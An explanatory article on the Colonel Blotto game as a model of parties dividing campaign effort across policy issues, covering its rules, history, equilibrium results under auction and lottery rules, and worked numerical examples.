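# The Colonel Blotto game as a model of electoral competition over policy issues

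## What is the Colonel Blotto game, and how can an election be read as one?

The Colonel Blotto game is a mathematical model from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Two players each have a fixed budget of some resource, such as soldiers, money, or hours, and divide it among several separate contests, called battlefields. Neither player sees the other's division before choosing. Whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it, however small the margin. Political scientists and economists adopted the game because parties in an election face much the same problem of dividing limited resources before they know how the other side will divide its own.

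Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a tutorial on the game for engineers, put the rules in compact form. There are *n* battlefields, and battlefield *j* has a value $v_j$ that is the same for both players. An allocation is a list of *n* amounts, none of them negative, that add up to no more than the player's budget. If player A chooses allocation $x$ and player B chooses $y$, then, ties aside, A's payoff is

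$$u_A(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,\mathbb{1}(x_j>y_j),$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and for 0 if it doesn't. A adds up the values of the battlefields where it outspent B, and B gets the rest. Ties need a rule of their own, and authors choose differently. Paarporn and Marden award every tie to the same player, which they consider harmless, while *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025), a paper on the version played in whole units, counts the battlefield as tied.

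Unused resources are worth nothing at the end of the game. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, a survey of this family of games, call such a budget "use-it-or-lose-it". This fits a campaign reasonably well, since advertising money left over after the election can no longer win votes. The fixed budget also ties the battlefields together, because a unit used on one is unavailable for the others. Kovenock and Roberson show that if players instead paid for the resources they used, had no budget limit, and cared only about the total value they won, they could treat each battlefield as a separate contest.

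### Three issues, ten units each

Suppose two parties each have ten units of campaign effort to divide among three issues of equal worth: health care, taxes and crime. They can assign only whole units, and a tie splits the issue between them. Each party has 66 ways to divide its ten units.

Suppose party A announces that it will spread its effort almost evenly, (4, 3, 3). Party B replies with (0, 5, 5), giving up health care but winning taxes and crime by five units to three. If A had announced (0, 5, 5) instead, B could have replied with (2, 6, 2), winning health care with only two units and taxes by six to five. But (2, 6, 2) loses to (4, 3, 3), the allocation A started with.

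| Announced allocation | A reply that beats it | Issues the reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 3) | (0, 5, 5) | taxes, crime |
| (0, 5, 5) | (2, 6, 2) | health care, taxes |
| (2, 6, 2) | (4, 3, 3) | health care, crime |

Every announced allocation, not just these three, loses to a rival who has seen it. Any division of ten units among three issues puts at least four units on one of them. The rival can leave that issue alone and put one more unit than the announcer on each of the other two, which takes at most eight units.

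A pure strategy is a single allocation, such as (4, 3, 3). A mixed strategy is a rule for drawing an allocation at random with set probabilities, so a rival may know the probabilities but can't know which allocation will be drawn. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, pure or mixed, in which neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. No pair of pure strategies in the ten-unit game is an equilibrium, because in any such pair at least one party is not ahead, and that party would do better by switching to an allocation that beats its rival's.

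Randomising helps, but not much if the probabilities are badly chosen. Suppose party A rolls a die to play each of the three allocations in the table with probability one third. Party B knows these probabilities but not the result of the roll, and plays (5, 0, 5). That beats (4, 3, 3) and (2, 6, 2), and draws with (0, 5, 5). A's mixture puts nearly half of A's effort into taxes on average, so B can concede taxes and compete for the other two issues. In an equilibrium, neither party's mixture has a weakness that the rival can exploit in this way. Paarporn and Marden cite a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann, under which a player has the same expected payoff in every equilibrium of such a game. When both parties have the same budget and the same options, that payoff is half of what is at stake, which here is an average of one and a half issues. An equilibrium mixture guarantees at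 least that average whatever the rival does.

The argument also depends on the game being constant-sum, which means that the two parties' payoffs always add up to the same total. Here the total is three, because the three issues are fully divided between the parties. Some authors score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so a two-to-one result gives one party +1 and the other −1. The total is then zero, but only the scale has changed. Under either scoring, one party can gain only at the other's expense, so they have nothing to bargain over. This is reasonable for two parties competing for a fixed number of seats, but less so if both stand to lose from, say, a campaign that keeps voters at home.

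### From hills to voters

The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921, in a version with three points to defend and equal forces on both sides. In June 1950 Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a memorandum for the US Air Force's research project RAND, set Colonel Blotto and "the enemy" to divide their forces among hills of different value. Paarporn and Marden credit the memorandum with introducing the colonel's name, but he is older than that. Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, trace him to a puzzle that Hubert Phillips published in *The Week-End Problems Book* in 1933, and found the name again in a 1949 journal paper by J. W. Tukey. (Washburn (2014), in *Blotto Games*, dates the colonel's first appearance to 1924.)

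The formula above is abstract, so using it to model an election requires deciding what a battlefield represents, what resource the parties allocate, how their allocations determine the result on each battlefield, and what the parties ultimately want. These decisions are largely independent, so two papers that both describe elections as Blotto games may differ on all four.

The literature has three main readings of what the battlefields are. In *A Tactical Lobbying Game* (Young, 1978), they are individual voters. Two lobbyists with equal budgets try to buy the members of a legislature, and each member goes to the higher offer. In *Blotto Politics* (Washburn, 2013), they are American states, and each state's electoral votes go to the party that spends the most there, after an adjustment for any head start. Voting districts work the same way, and *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà,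 Edelman and Jayanti, 2020) suggests them as battlefields for India and the United Kingdom. In *Elephants, Donkeys, and Colonel Blotto* (Yamshchikov and Rezagholi, 2018), the battlefields are policy issues.

The same advertisement would count differently under each of these readings. Suppose a presidential candidate buys television time in Pennsylvania and uses it to promise a cap on the price of insulin. If states are the battlefields, the cost of the airtime counts as spending on Pennsylvania, whatever the advertisement is about. If issues are the battlefields, the same cost counts as spending on health care, wherever the advertisement runs. If voters are the battlefields, the airtime may not count at all, and what matters is how much the promised cap is worth to a particular voter, such as a diabetic pensioner, compared with what the other candidate offers her.

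What counts as a reply also depends on whether the battlefields are states or issues. Suppose one candidate advertises on health care in Pennsylvania, and the opponent responds with an advertisement about crime there. This is a direct counter-attack if the battlefields are states, but a move to a different battlefield if they are issues. Responding with an advertisement about health care in Arizona would be a direct counter-attack only if the battlefields are issues.

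Treating issues as the battlefields is also the most demanding of the three readings, because the modeller must assume how victories on issues become votes. A voter who is won over casts a vote, and a state delivers a known number of electoral votes, but no ballot paper has a line for health care. Yamshchikov and Rezagholi motivate their model with the simple assumption that the party that wins the most issues wins the election. The modeller must also decide how many issues there are. Both parties recognise Pennsylvania's borders, but "the economy" can be one battlefield or ten.

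Yamshchikov and Rezagholi suggest that the budget could represent a party's media money or the effort its politicians put into an issue. Paarporn and Marden mention advertisements, speaking engagements and rallies. Any of these fits the game if the total is fixed and a unit used in one place can't be used elsewhere. A candidate's time meets both conditions almost perfectly. Money meets the first less well, since a party that spots an opening can try to raise more. Some campaign assets, such as a well-liked party leader or a good voter database, fail the second. They are closer to what Kovenock and Roberson call "infrastructure", an investment that raises a player's strength on every battlefield at once.

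**How spending decides a battlefield.** Under the auction rule, used in the original game, the party that spends more on a battlefield is certain to win it, so one extra dollar can flip a whole state. Nobody believes this literally, and Kovenock and Roberson describe the rule as a way of modelling contests in which chance plays little part. The main alternative in their survey is the lottery rule, under which a party's chance of winning a battlefield equals its share of the total spent there. Washburn makes a smaller change, giving a party a head start in its own strongholds. Spending still determines the winner with certainty, but a rival has to outspend the party by some margin to win the state.

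With a count objective, a party tries to win as many battlefields, or as much total value, as it can. With a majority objective, it tries to win more than half and gains nothing from a larger margin. A party competing for seats in a proportional parliament seems closer to the count objective, and a candidate for president of the United States to the majority objective. The difference doesn't show in the three-issue example. Young points out that with three battlefields and equal budgets the two objectives are essentially the same because, ties aside, each side wins either one or two battlefields. With five issues, a party already certain of winning three would still compete for a fourth under the count objective, but would have no reason to under the majority objective.

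### What spending on an issue does to voters

A campaign message about an issue can do at least two things, whereas a soldier on a battlefield does only one, and campaign researchers use separate terms for the message's effects.

Salience is the weight a voter gives to an issue when choosing between parties. Priming is campaigning that raises an issue's salience without changing which party the voter prefers on it. Persuasion is campaigning that improves the voter's view of a party on the issue. Issue ownership is a party's lasting reputation for being better able to handle an issue than other parties.

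*Voter Priming Campaigns* (Shaki, Aumann and Kraus, 2024) uses a formula that shows the difference between priming and persuasion. Each voter has a score for each party on each issue, which is the probability of voting for that party if only that issue mattered. The voter's actual probability of voting for the party is the average of these scores, weighted by each issue's salience. Suppose a voter would back party A with probability 0.7 on health care alone and 0.4 on crime alone. If she weights the two issues equally, she votes for A with probability 0.55. Priming that lifts the weight of health care to 0.8 raises this to 0.64, although she thinks no better of A than before. Persuasion that lifts A's score on crime to 0.6, with the weights left equal, raises it to 0.65. Real advertisements probably do some of both, and *Campaign contests* (Denter, 2020) assumes that spending on an issue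 both makes the candidate look better on it and makes the issue more important.

Issue ownership is the least clear of these terms. The political scientist John Petrocik defined it in 1996 as a reputation for "being better able than other parties to 'handle' a problem", and most electoral research follows him in treating it as competence. In *Issue Ownership*, Van der Brug (2017) objects that this definition conflates competence with commitment. Voters may strongly associate a Green party with the environment without thinking it especially capable of handling environmental policy. He would drop competence from the definition and consider only which issues a party puts first.

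Persuasion fits easily into the Blotto game, since the parties' efforts on an issue oppose each other and the larger effort wins. Priming is harder to fit in. In the model of Shaki and colleagues, a dollar spent on health care raises the issue's salience by the same amount whichever party spends it, so the parties' spending adds up instead of competing as it would in Blotto.

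## How should the game be played, and what does the solution predict?

A party can safely commit to a fixed allocation only if its budget is far larger than its rival's. If there are *n* issues of equal worth and the stronger party has more than *n* times the weaker party's budget, it can put more than the weaker party's entire budget on each issue and win them all. With seven issues and a budget of 100, this works against any rival with less than about 14.3.

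If the weaker party has more than one *n*th of the stronger party's budget, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. Whatever allocation the stronger party picks, at least one issue gets no more than one *n*th of its budget, and the weaker party can win that issue by spending everything there. The weaker party would therefore have to win something in any equilibrium. This is impossible because the stronger party can outspend any fixed allocation of the weaker party on every issue at once.

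*The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* shows that, with equal budgets, the kind of reply that beat every announced allocation in the ten-unit game works whenever there are three or more issues, so these games have no pure equilibrium either.

### Equal budgets

Each draw from a mixed strategy in this game is a whole list of amounts, so it is easier to look at one issue at a time. The marginal distribution on an issue gives the probability of each amount that a mixed strategy puts there, whatever it puts elsewhere. Under a count objective, the rival's strategy affects a party's expected number of wins only through its marginal distributions, because expected wins add up across issues.

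Suppose that both parties have a budget of *B*, which they can now divide as finely as they like, and that the rival's spending on each issue is uniform between 0 and 2*B*/*n*. Uniform means that every amount in the range is equally likely. The average is *B*/*n* per issue, so the rival spends *B* in total. A party that puts $x$ on an issue then wins it with probability

$$\frac{x}{2B/n}=\frac{nx}{2B}\qquad\text{for } 0\le x\le \frac{2B}{n},$$

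and is certain to win it with any larger amount. Its chance of winning rises in proportion to its spending until it reaches 1. Over all the issues its expected number of wins is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min\!\left(1,\frac{n x_j}{2B}\right)\;\le\;\frac{n}{2B}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j\;\le\;\frac{n}{2}.$$

The party reaches *n*/2, the most it can get, with any allocation that spends its whole budget and puts no more than 2*B*/*n* on any issue.

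In the earlier example of three issues and ten units, the range runs from 0 to 6.67. The allocation (4, 3, 3) wins the three issues with probabilities 0.6, 0.45 and 0.45, so it wins 1.5 issues on average. The allocation (0, 5, 5) also wins 1.5 on average, with a probability of 0.75 on each of the last two issues. But (8, 1, 1) wins only 1.3 on average, because the 1.33 units above 6.67 on the first issue don't increase the chance of winning it.

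If both parties randomise in this way, neither can gain by changing its strategy, so they are in equilibrium. Each party is then indifferent between the allocations in the range, but it randomises because its rival could exploit a predictable one.

Gross and Wagner used the same calculation to check their 1950 solution for three hills. They suspected that every solution for three equal hills and equal forces had uniform marginal distributions, but couldn't prove it. The economist Brian Roberson published a proof in 2006, as part of a theorem that also covers unequal budgets.

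### A budget of 100 against a budget of 60

Let *S* be the stronger party's budget, *W* the weaker party's, and $r=W/S$ the ratio between them. Kovenock and Roberson restate the 2006 theorem in their survey. It applies to three or more battlefields of equal value when $2/n<r\le 1$. Under those conditions, two mixed strategies that respect the budgets form an equilibrium if and only if they have these marginal distributions on every battlefield:

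$$F_S(x)=\frac{x}{2S/n},\qquad F_W(x)=(1-r)+r\,\frac{x}{2S/n},\qquad 0\le x\le \frac{2S}{n}.$$

Here $F(x)$ is the probability of spending $x$ or less on a battlefield. The stronger party's spending is uniform, as before. The weaker party spends nothing on a battlefield with probability $1-r$, and otherwise draws its spending from the same uniform distribution as the stronger party. The weaker party wins $nr/2$ battlefields on average.

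Suppose two parties with budgets of 100 and 60 compete over seven issues. The ratio is 0.6, well above the threshold of 2/7, or 0.29. The stronger party spends uniformly between 0 and 28.6 on each issue, with an average of 14.3. The weaker party skips each issue with probability 0.4. When it does contest an issue it spends 14.3 on average, just like its rival, so it wins half of the issues it contests. It contests 4.2 issues on average and therefore expects to win 2.1, leaving 4.9 to the stronger party. One play of the game might go like this:

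| Issue | Stronger party | Weaker party | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 5 | 0 | stronger |
| Health care | 19 | 22 | weaker |
| Crime | 6 | 0 | stronger |
| Immigration | 24 | 15 | stronger |
| Education | 3 | 9 | weaker |
| Housing | 27 | 0 | stronger |
| Environment | 16 | 14 | stronger |
| Total | 100 | 60 | |

The stronger party wasted nearly all of its 27 units on housing, but it couldn't have known that.

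Kovenock and Roberson call the weaker party's behaviour "guerrilla warfare" and the stronger party's "stochastic complete coverage", since the stronger party puts at least something on every issue. The weaker party has good reason to leave gaps. Suppose it spread itself more thinly and spent uniformly between 0 and 17.1 on every issue, as it should against a rival that also had 60. The stronger party could then win 100/17.1, or about 5.8, issues on average by keeping its own spending within that range. The weaker party would be left with 1.2 issues instead of 2.1. (Under the lottery rule, for which Friedman found a solution in 1958, both parties cover every issue and neither randomises.)

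The condition that $r$ exceed 2/*n* ensures that the weaker party's budget is larger than 2*S*/*n*, the top of the spending range. In the example the top is 28.6, which a party with only 20 units can't reach. In *Errata*, a two-page correction to his original article, Roberson (2010) gives the solution for ratios from 1/(*n* − 1) up to and including 2/*n*. With 20 units against 100, the weaker party skips each issue with probability 5/7 and otherwise spends anything from 0 to 20 on it. It can do this by picking two issues at random and putting a uniformly random part of its budget on one and the rest on the other. The stronger party can respond on each issue by spending, with probability 0.43, exactly 20, which is the most its rival could spend there, and otherwise a uniformly random smaller amount.

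| Weaker party's budget (rival has 100) | Chance that it skips a given issue | Issues it expects to win, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

With seven issues and a budget of 100 for the stronger party, the weaker party's prospects fall in a series of jumps once its budget drops below 16.7, as Paarporn and Marden point out, and reach zero at 14.3. For the version in which parties can spend only whole units, *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* solves most cases but leaves a middle range open. In this example, that range is budgets of 15 to 27 for the weaker party.

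### Seven auctions at once

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins the prize, but every bidder pays its bid. Election campaigns share this feature because a party doesn't get back the money it spends on issues it loses. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2010) explains why each battlefield in a Blotto game behaves like a separate all-pay auction.

Although leftover money is worthless in the Blotto game, a unit spent on crime still has a cost, because the party can't also spend it on housing. Call this opportunity cost $\lambda$ and let $v$ be the value of an issue. If the rival spends $x$ or less with probability $F(x)$, a party that spends $x$ gains

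$$vF(x)-\lambda x .$$

The party is willing to spend any amount in a range only if this gain is the same throughout the range. So $F$ must rise in a straight line with slope $\lambda/v$, as it does for a uniform distribution. The party acts as if it were bidding for a prize worth $v/\lambda$ in an ordinary all-pay auction with no budget limit.

In the example of 100 against 60, an extra unit would win the weaker party 0.035 of an issue on average, and the stronger party only 0.021. Measured in units of budget, winning an issue is therefore worth 28.6 to the weaker party and 47.6 to the stronger one. In the standard solution of a two-bidder all-pay auction, the bidder with the lower valuation stays out with probability 1 − 28.6/47.6 = 0.4 and otherwise bids uniformly up to 28.6. This matches the solution of the Blotto game. Because the weaker party gains more from each extra unit, a donation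 of ten units would also help it more, winning it about a third of an issue on average.

The auction view helps to relax the assumption that leftover money is worthless, which is doubtful for a party that can save for the next election. Roberson and Kvasov drop this assumption, so each party weighs the value of an issue against the money it spends there. Kovenock and Roberson's survey gives the resulting formulas. Suppose winning an issue is worth 20 units of money to either party. The party with 60 still spends everything, but the party with 100 spends only about 65 and keeps the rest. Both still randomise as the theorem prescribes, but for budgets of 65 and 60, so the richer party loses most of its advantage and the poorer party expects to win 3.2 issues instead of 2.1.

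### Making every draw add up

A party needs a joint distribution, a rule for drawing all seven amounts together, as well as the marginal distributions. For the stronger party, each amount must be uniform between 0 and 28.6, and the total must always be exactly 100. If it drew the amounts independently, the total would average 100 but would miss it by more than 20 roughly a third of the time. Finding a joint distribution that meets both conditions was the hard part of the problem.

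Borel and his co-author Ville solved it for three battlefields and equal budgets in 1938, and Gross and Wagner describe one of the solutions as a geometric recipe:

1. Draw an equilateral triangle with one side for each issue, and inscribe a circle in it.
2. Place a hemisphere on the circle, like a dome, and pick a point on its surface at random, with equal areas equally likely.
3. Drop the point straight down into the triangle.
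4. Divide the budget among the issues in proportion to the point's distances from the three sides.

The three amounts always add up to the budget because the three distances add up to the height of the triangle, wherever the point lands. Each amount is uniformly distributed because the area of a sphere's surface between two parallel planes that cut it depends only on how far apart the planes are. The point's distance from any side is therefore equally likely to take any value between zero and the diameter of the circle. That diameter is two thirds of the triangle's height, so each issue gets between zero and two thirds of the budget, as the equal-budget solution requires.

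For seven issues and equal budgets, the same method works with a regular seven-sided figure. Gross and Wagner also found a method that spreads the points over a hexagon instead of a disk. They then replaced the hexagon with ever smaller hexagons arranged like a snowflake, until the region in use had almost no area. *Two notes on the blotto game* gives a solution whose allocations form a one-dimensional set.

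All these recipes have the same marginal distributions and the same expected payoff, so the theory predicts how much a party spends on each issue but only weakly constrains which issues it combines. Because the total is fixed, it does predict that more spending on one issue goes, on average, with less on another. If spending has the same variance on every issue, the average correlation between two issues must be −1/(*n* − 1), or −1/6 for seven issues.

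The polygons are of limited help when budgets differ, as Kovenock and Roberson (2015) explain in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*. A polygon gives access to only a two-dimensional slice of the possible allocations, and a weaker party that must often spend exactly zero on an issue may need allocations outside that slice. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Colonel Blotto game*, Roberson instead found the marginal distributions first and then constructed joint distributions for three or more issues, working directly with the set of all allocations that use up the budget.

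### A budget that binds only on average

The General Lotto game avoids this last step by relaxing the budget. A party may overspend in some draws as long as its average spending stays within the limit. It can then use any marginal distributions whose averages add up to no more than the budget, and draw its seven amounts independently. Roger Myerson adopted an average budget in 1993 to study elections with more than two candidates.

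Paarporn and Marden give the solution for any two budgets. The weaker party wins an expected share of $W/(2S)$ of the total value, however many battlefields there are. In the example that is 30 per cent of seven issues, or 2.1, the same as in the Blotto game. For equally valued issues, the two games give the same result whenever the budget ratio is between 2/*n* and 1. Below that range the weaker party does better than in the Blotto game, because its budget only has to hold on average, so it can spend little most of the time and occasionally make a large attack. With 20 units against 100 it expects to win 0.7 issues instead of the 0.57 it would win in the Blotto game, and with 10 units it expects to win 0.35 instead of nothing.

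Paarporn and Marden consider General Lotto an accurate approximation of Colonel Blotto with about ten or more battlefields. With fewer issues, its accuracy depends heavily on the ratio of the budgets. With only three, the two games give different answers when the weaker party has less than two thirds of its rival's budget. A campaign with a fixed bank balance is closer to Blotto, while one that can borrow one week and repay in another is arguably closer to Lotto.

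### Issues of unequal value

Voters usually care about some issues more than others. If issue *j* is worth $v_j$ out of a total value of *V*, and both parties agree on these values, spending on it ranges from 0 to $2Sv_j/V$. A party then gets the same expected value from a unit of money on every issue, because an issue that is worth more also costs proportionately more to win. If health care is worth twice as much as each of six other issues and both parties have 100, they spend uniformly between 0 and 50 on health care and between 0 and 25 on each of the others.

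In the General Lotto solution with unequal budgets, the weaker party skips each issue with the same probability, $1-W/S$, regardless of the issue's value. A party with 60 per cent of its rival's budget would ignore even the most important issue four times out of ten. It would compete on that issue no more often than on any other, but would spend more when it did. A study of real campaigns could check this surprising prediction.

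A party can use the same marginal distributions in the Blotto game only if it can combine them so that its allocations across issues always add up to its budget. Kovenock and Roberson's 2015 paper proves that this is possible if there are enough issues of each value. At a ratio of 0.6, there must be at least four issues of each value, so the proof doesn't cover a game with one double-value issue and six ordinary ones. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) credits later work with establishing exactly when such a combination exists.

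The parties should not randomise, however, if their budgets are equal and one issue is worth more than all the others put together. Both should then put everything on that issue, because a party that moved its money elsewhere could win every other issue and still come out behind. Gross and Wagner noted this for three hills, and the same argument holds for any number of issues. If the economy dominates a campaign to this extent, the game predicts complete issue convergence, with both parties stressing the economy.

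### Parties that care about different issues

So far, each issue has been worth the same to both parties, which is reasonable if they care only about votes. But a Green party may want to win the climate debate for its own sake, and a party's donors may insist that it compete hard on taxes. The parties then value the issues differently, so the game is no longer constant-sum. Both can gain, for instance, if each gives up an issue that only its rival cares about.

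Kovenock and Roberson solved the General Lotto game for this case and found that it can have several equilibria with different payoffs. In their main example, the parties have equal budgets and place the same value on 10 per cent of the issues. Party A values another 45 per cent of the issues nine times as much as party B does, and party B values the remaining 45 per cent nine times as much as party A does. This game has five equilibria. In the even one, each party wins 82 per cent of the total value it places on the issues. In the most lopsided ones, one party wins 93 per cent and the other 54 per cent.

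Their formulas also show where the money goes in these equilibria:

| | Even: A | Even: B | Lopsided: A | Lopsided: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of budget on the two shared issues | 50% | 50% | 17% | 3% |
| Share on A's nine issues | 45% | 5% | 16% | under 1% |
| Share on B's nine issues | 5% | 45% | 67% | 97% |
| Share of own total value won | 82% | 82% | 93% | 54% |

In the even equilibrium, the parties mostly leave each other's issues alone and fight over the two they value equally. This looks much like issue divergence, with each party stressing its own topics. In the lopsided equilibrium, A spends two thirds of its budget on issues it hardly values. B has to spend nearly all of its budget defending them, so it can't challenge A elsewhere. A can then hold its own issues with little spending, which frees the money for the attack. B would gain nothing by retaliating, since A's issues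 are worth little to it.

The budgets and values don't determine which of these equilibria the parties will reach. Kovenock and Roberson show that multiple equilibria remain even when all these numbers change slightly. A party's expectations about its rival now matter, because an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the party its equilibrium payoff whatever the rival does. If the parties play strategies from different equilibria, the result may not be an equilibrium.

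For a campaign with few issues, these results are better established for an average budget than for a fixed one. Kovenock and Roberson also find multiple equilibria in the Blotto game, but their proof again applies only when there are many issues of each type. In this example, each of the two disputed groups must have at least 18 issues for the proof to cover the even equilibrium, and more than a hundred for it to cover the most lopsided ones.

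## What changes if spending only improves the odds, or if only a majority counts?

Under the auction rule, a party that spends 15 units on housing against a rival's 14 wins the issue for certain. Under the lottery rule, its chance of winning is its share of the total spent, 15/29, or about 52 per cent. Being outspent by one unit then barely lowers a party's chance of winning, so it has much less reason to hide its plans.

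### Friedman's solution

Friedman worked out the equilibrium under the lottery rule in 1958, while studying how rival firms should divide their advertising budgets. Suppose party A has a budget of *X* and spends $x_j$ on issue *j*, while party B has *Y* and spends $y_j$. With a count objective, A wants to maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,\frac{x_j}{x_j+y_j}.$$

One more unit on issue *j* raises A's expected total at the rate on the left below, and one more unit from B raises B's at the rate on the right:

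$$\frac{v_j\,y_j}{(x_j+y_j)^2}=\lambda_A,\qquad \frac{v_j\,x_j}{(x_j+y_j)^2}=\lambda_B .$$

In equilibrium, $\lambda_A$ has to be the same on every issue, because A would otherwise move money to the issue with the higher return. The same goes for B and $\lambda_B$. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $y_j/x_j=\lambda_A/\lambda_B$, so B's spending is the same multiple of A's on every issue. That multiple can only be *Y*/*X*, the ratio of their budgets. Putting it back into the first equation shows that spending is proportional to value:

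$$x_j=\frac{v_j}{V}\,X,\qquad y_j=\frac{v_j}{V}\,Y,$$

where *V* is the total value of the issues. A rich party and a poor one therefore divide their budgets in the same percentages, and A wins each issue with probability *X*/(*X* + *Y*).

Neither party needs to randomise, because each extra unit a party spends on an issue improves its odds of winning that issue by less than the one before. A party that tossed a coin to choose between two allocations would do better to play the average of the two.

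In the example with seven equal issues and budgets of 100 and 60, the stronger party spends 14.3 on each issue and the weaker party 8.6. The weaker party wins each issue with probability 0.375 and expects 2.6 wins, compared with 2.1 under the auction rule. If it instead used guerrilla tactics, dropping three issues and spending 15 on each of the other four, it would win all four against 14.3 under the auction rule. Under the lottery rule, it would win each of the four with a probability of only 0.51, which gives about two wins on average.

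| Weaker party's budget (rival has 100) | Expected wins out of seven, auction rule | Expected wins out of seven, lottery rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.64 |

Duffy and Matros (2015), in *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, extended Friedman's theorem to any number of parties. Each party still divides its budget among the issues in proportion to their values, and its expected share of the total value equals its share of the parties' combined budget.

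The theorem assumes that the parties agree on what each issue is worth. Osório (2013), in *The lottery Blotto game*, dropped that assumption and computed all the pure equilibria. Suppose two parties with equal budgets contest climate and taxes. A values climate three times as much as taxes, and B the reverse. With each party's own values substituted, the conditions above have one solution, in which each party spends three quarters of its budget on its favourite issue and wins that issue with probability 0.75.

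If the ratio is nine to one instead of three to one, there are three equilibria. In the even one, each party spends 90 per cent of its budget on its favourite issue. In the second, B spends 54 per cent of its budget attacking A on climate, and A has to spend 99 per cent of its own there in defence. The third is the mirror image of the second. The lopsided equilibria of the General Lotto game had the same pattern, so the lottery rule removes the randomness but does not determine which equilibrium the parties will reach.

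### Between the lottery and the auction

The lottery and auction rules are two points on a scale. A common way to connect them is to raise spending to a power *r*, so that A wins an issue with probability

$$\frac{x^r}{x^r+y^r}.$$

Setting the exponent *r* to 1 gives the lottery rule, and as *r* grows the rule approaches the auction rule. A party that spends 15 against its rival's 10 wins with probability 0.60 if *r* is 1, 0.69 if it is 2, and 0.98 if it is 10.

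Kovenock and Roberson credit a 2005 paper by Robson with solving the game for exponents up to 1. Dividing one party's condition by the other's still gives the same spending ratio on every issue, so both parties again spend in proportion to value, and only the odds change. With an exponent of 0.5, the party with 60 units expects 3.1 wins. *Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game* proves that a pure equilibrium exists for any values and budgets if the exponent is at most 1 on every battlefield. It also gives examples in which a higher exponent on just one battlefield rules out a pure equilibrium.

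When the exponent is above 1, the first few units spent on an issue achieve almost nothing, which gives the weaker party a reason to concentrate. If the exponent is 2 and the stronger party spends 14.3 units on every issue, the weaker party wins 1.85 issues on average by spreading its 60 units evenly, but 2.10 by spending 15 units on each of four issues. But if the weaker party settled on those four, the stronger party would cut its spending on the other three to almost nothing, and the weaker party would want to return to them. At this exponent, no pair of fixed allocations is stable. For these budgets, the even spread stops being an equilibrium at an exponent of about 1.5.

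*Approximate Equilibria in Non-constant-sum Colonel Blotto and Lottery Blotto Games* offers a simple strategy for such cases. The party draws an amount for each battlefield independently, then scales them all to fit its budget. The result is close to an equilibrium if there are many battlefields, so the strategy is less useful with seven issues.

Robson also studied a variant of this rule and found equilibria in which one or both players stay out of some battlefields altogether. In guerrilla warfare, by contrast, the weaker party skips issues at random. A party that ignored the environment in every campaign would fit Robson's variant better than the auction rule.

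### When only a majority counts

A party that aims only for a majority cares about an issue only as far as it might decide the overall result. In 1989 the political scientist James Snyder compared parties that maximise their expected number of seats with parties that maximise their chance of a majority. His parties have no fixed budget and treat money as a cost, so they can choose to save it.

Kovenock and Roberson restate his result for two evenly matched parties under the lottery rule. A party that wants as many seats as possible treats each seat as a separate contest and spends a quarter of the seat's value on it. A party that wants a majority multiplies the value of overall victory by the probability that a seat is decisive, meaning that the other seats split evenly, and spends a quarter of the result on that seat. This probability is 1/2 with three seats, 3/8 with five and 5/16 with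 seven.

Spending per seat falls as seats are added, but total spending rises. Each party spends 47 per cent of the value of victory with five seats, and would spend 55 per cent with seven. An even chance of victory is worth only 50 per cent, so with seven seats each party would do better to spend nothing. Klumpp and Polborn showed in 2006 that no pure equilibrium exists with seven or more seats. The parties then randomise their total spending but still spread it evenly across the seats.

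That difficulty comes from the option to save. In the seven-issue example, with budgets fixed at 100 and 60, an even spread gives the weaker party a 24 per cent chance of winning at least four issues, and concentrating on five issues would cut this to 14 per cent.

**Issues of unequal weight.** Parties spend differently under the two objectives when some issues count for more than others. Duffy and Matros consider five battlefields worth 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, where a party needs 4 of the 7 points for a majority. Both parties put 3/7 of their budgets (43 per cent) on the battlefield worth 3 under a count objective, and 7/11 (64 per cent) under a majority objective with equal budgets.

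The large issue decides the result unless one party wins all four small ones. The parties can split the small issues in 16 ways, and the large issue is decisive in 14 of them. Each small issue is decisive in only 2 of the 16 ways the other four issues can be split. Dividing the budget in the proportions 14, 2, 2, 2 and 2 gives the shares above. These shares are called the Banzhaf power index, and Lake published a theorem in 1979 showing that parties with equal budgets always spend according to it.

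Parties may spend nothing on an issue that has some value. Suppose four issues are worth 5, 4, 3 and 1. Any two of the first three make a majority, so the fourth can never change the result. Under a count objective, the parties would spend 38, 31, 23 and 8 per cent of their budgets on the four issues, but under a majority objective they would spend a third on each of the first three and nothing on the fourth. Duffy and Matros's proof covers this case as long as neither budget is more than three times the other.

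With five or more battlefields and unequal budgets, the Banzhaf index no longer gives the right shares in general. In the first example, budgets of 100 and 60 would lower the large issue's share slightly, to 62 per cent, because the richer party is more likely to win all the small issues, and then the large one doesn't affect the outcome. Duffy and Matros prove that any pure equilibrium must have these shares, but they don't prove that one exists.

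**The auction rule with a majority objective.** An even spread protects the stronger party only if its rival's budget is small enough. If the stronger party puts 14.3 units on each of seven issues, its rival needs just over 57.1 units to win four of them. A rival with 55 units cannot win a majority, so the stronger party doesn't need to randomise. A rival with 60 can win the election by putting 15 units on each of four issues. No other fixed allocation would protect the stronger party against that rival, because the four issues where it puts the least never total more than 57.1 units.

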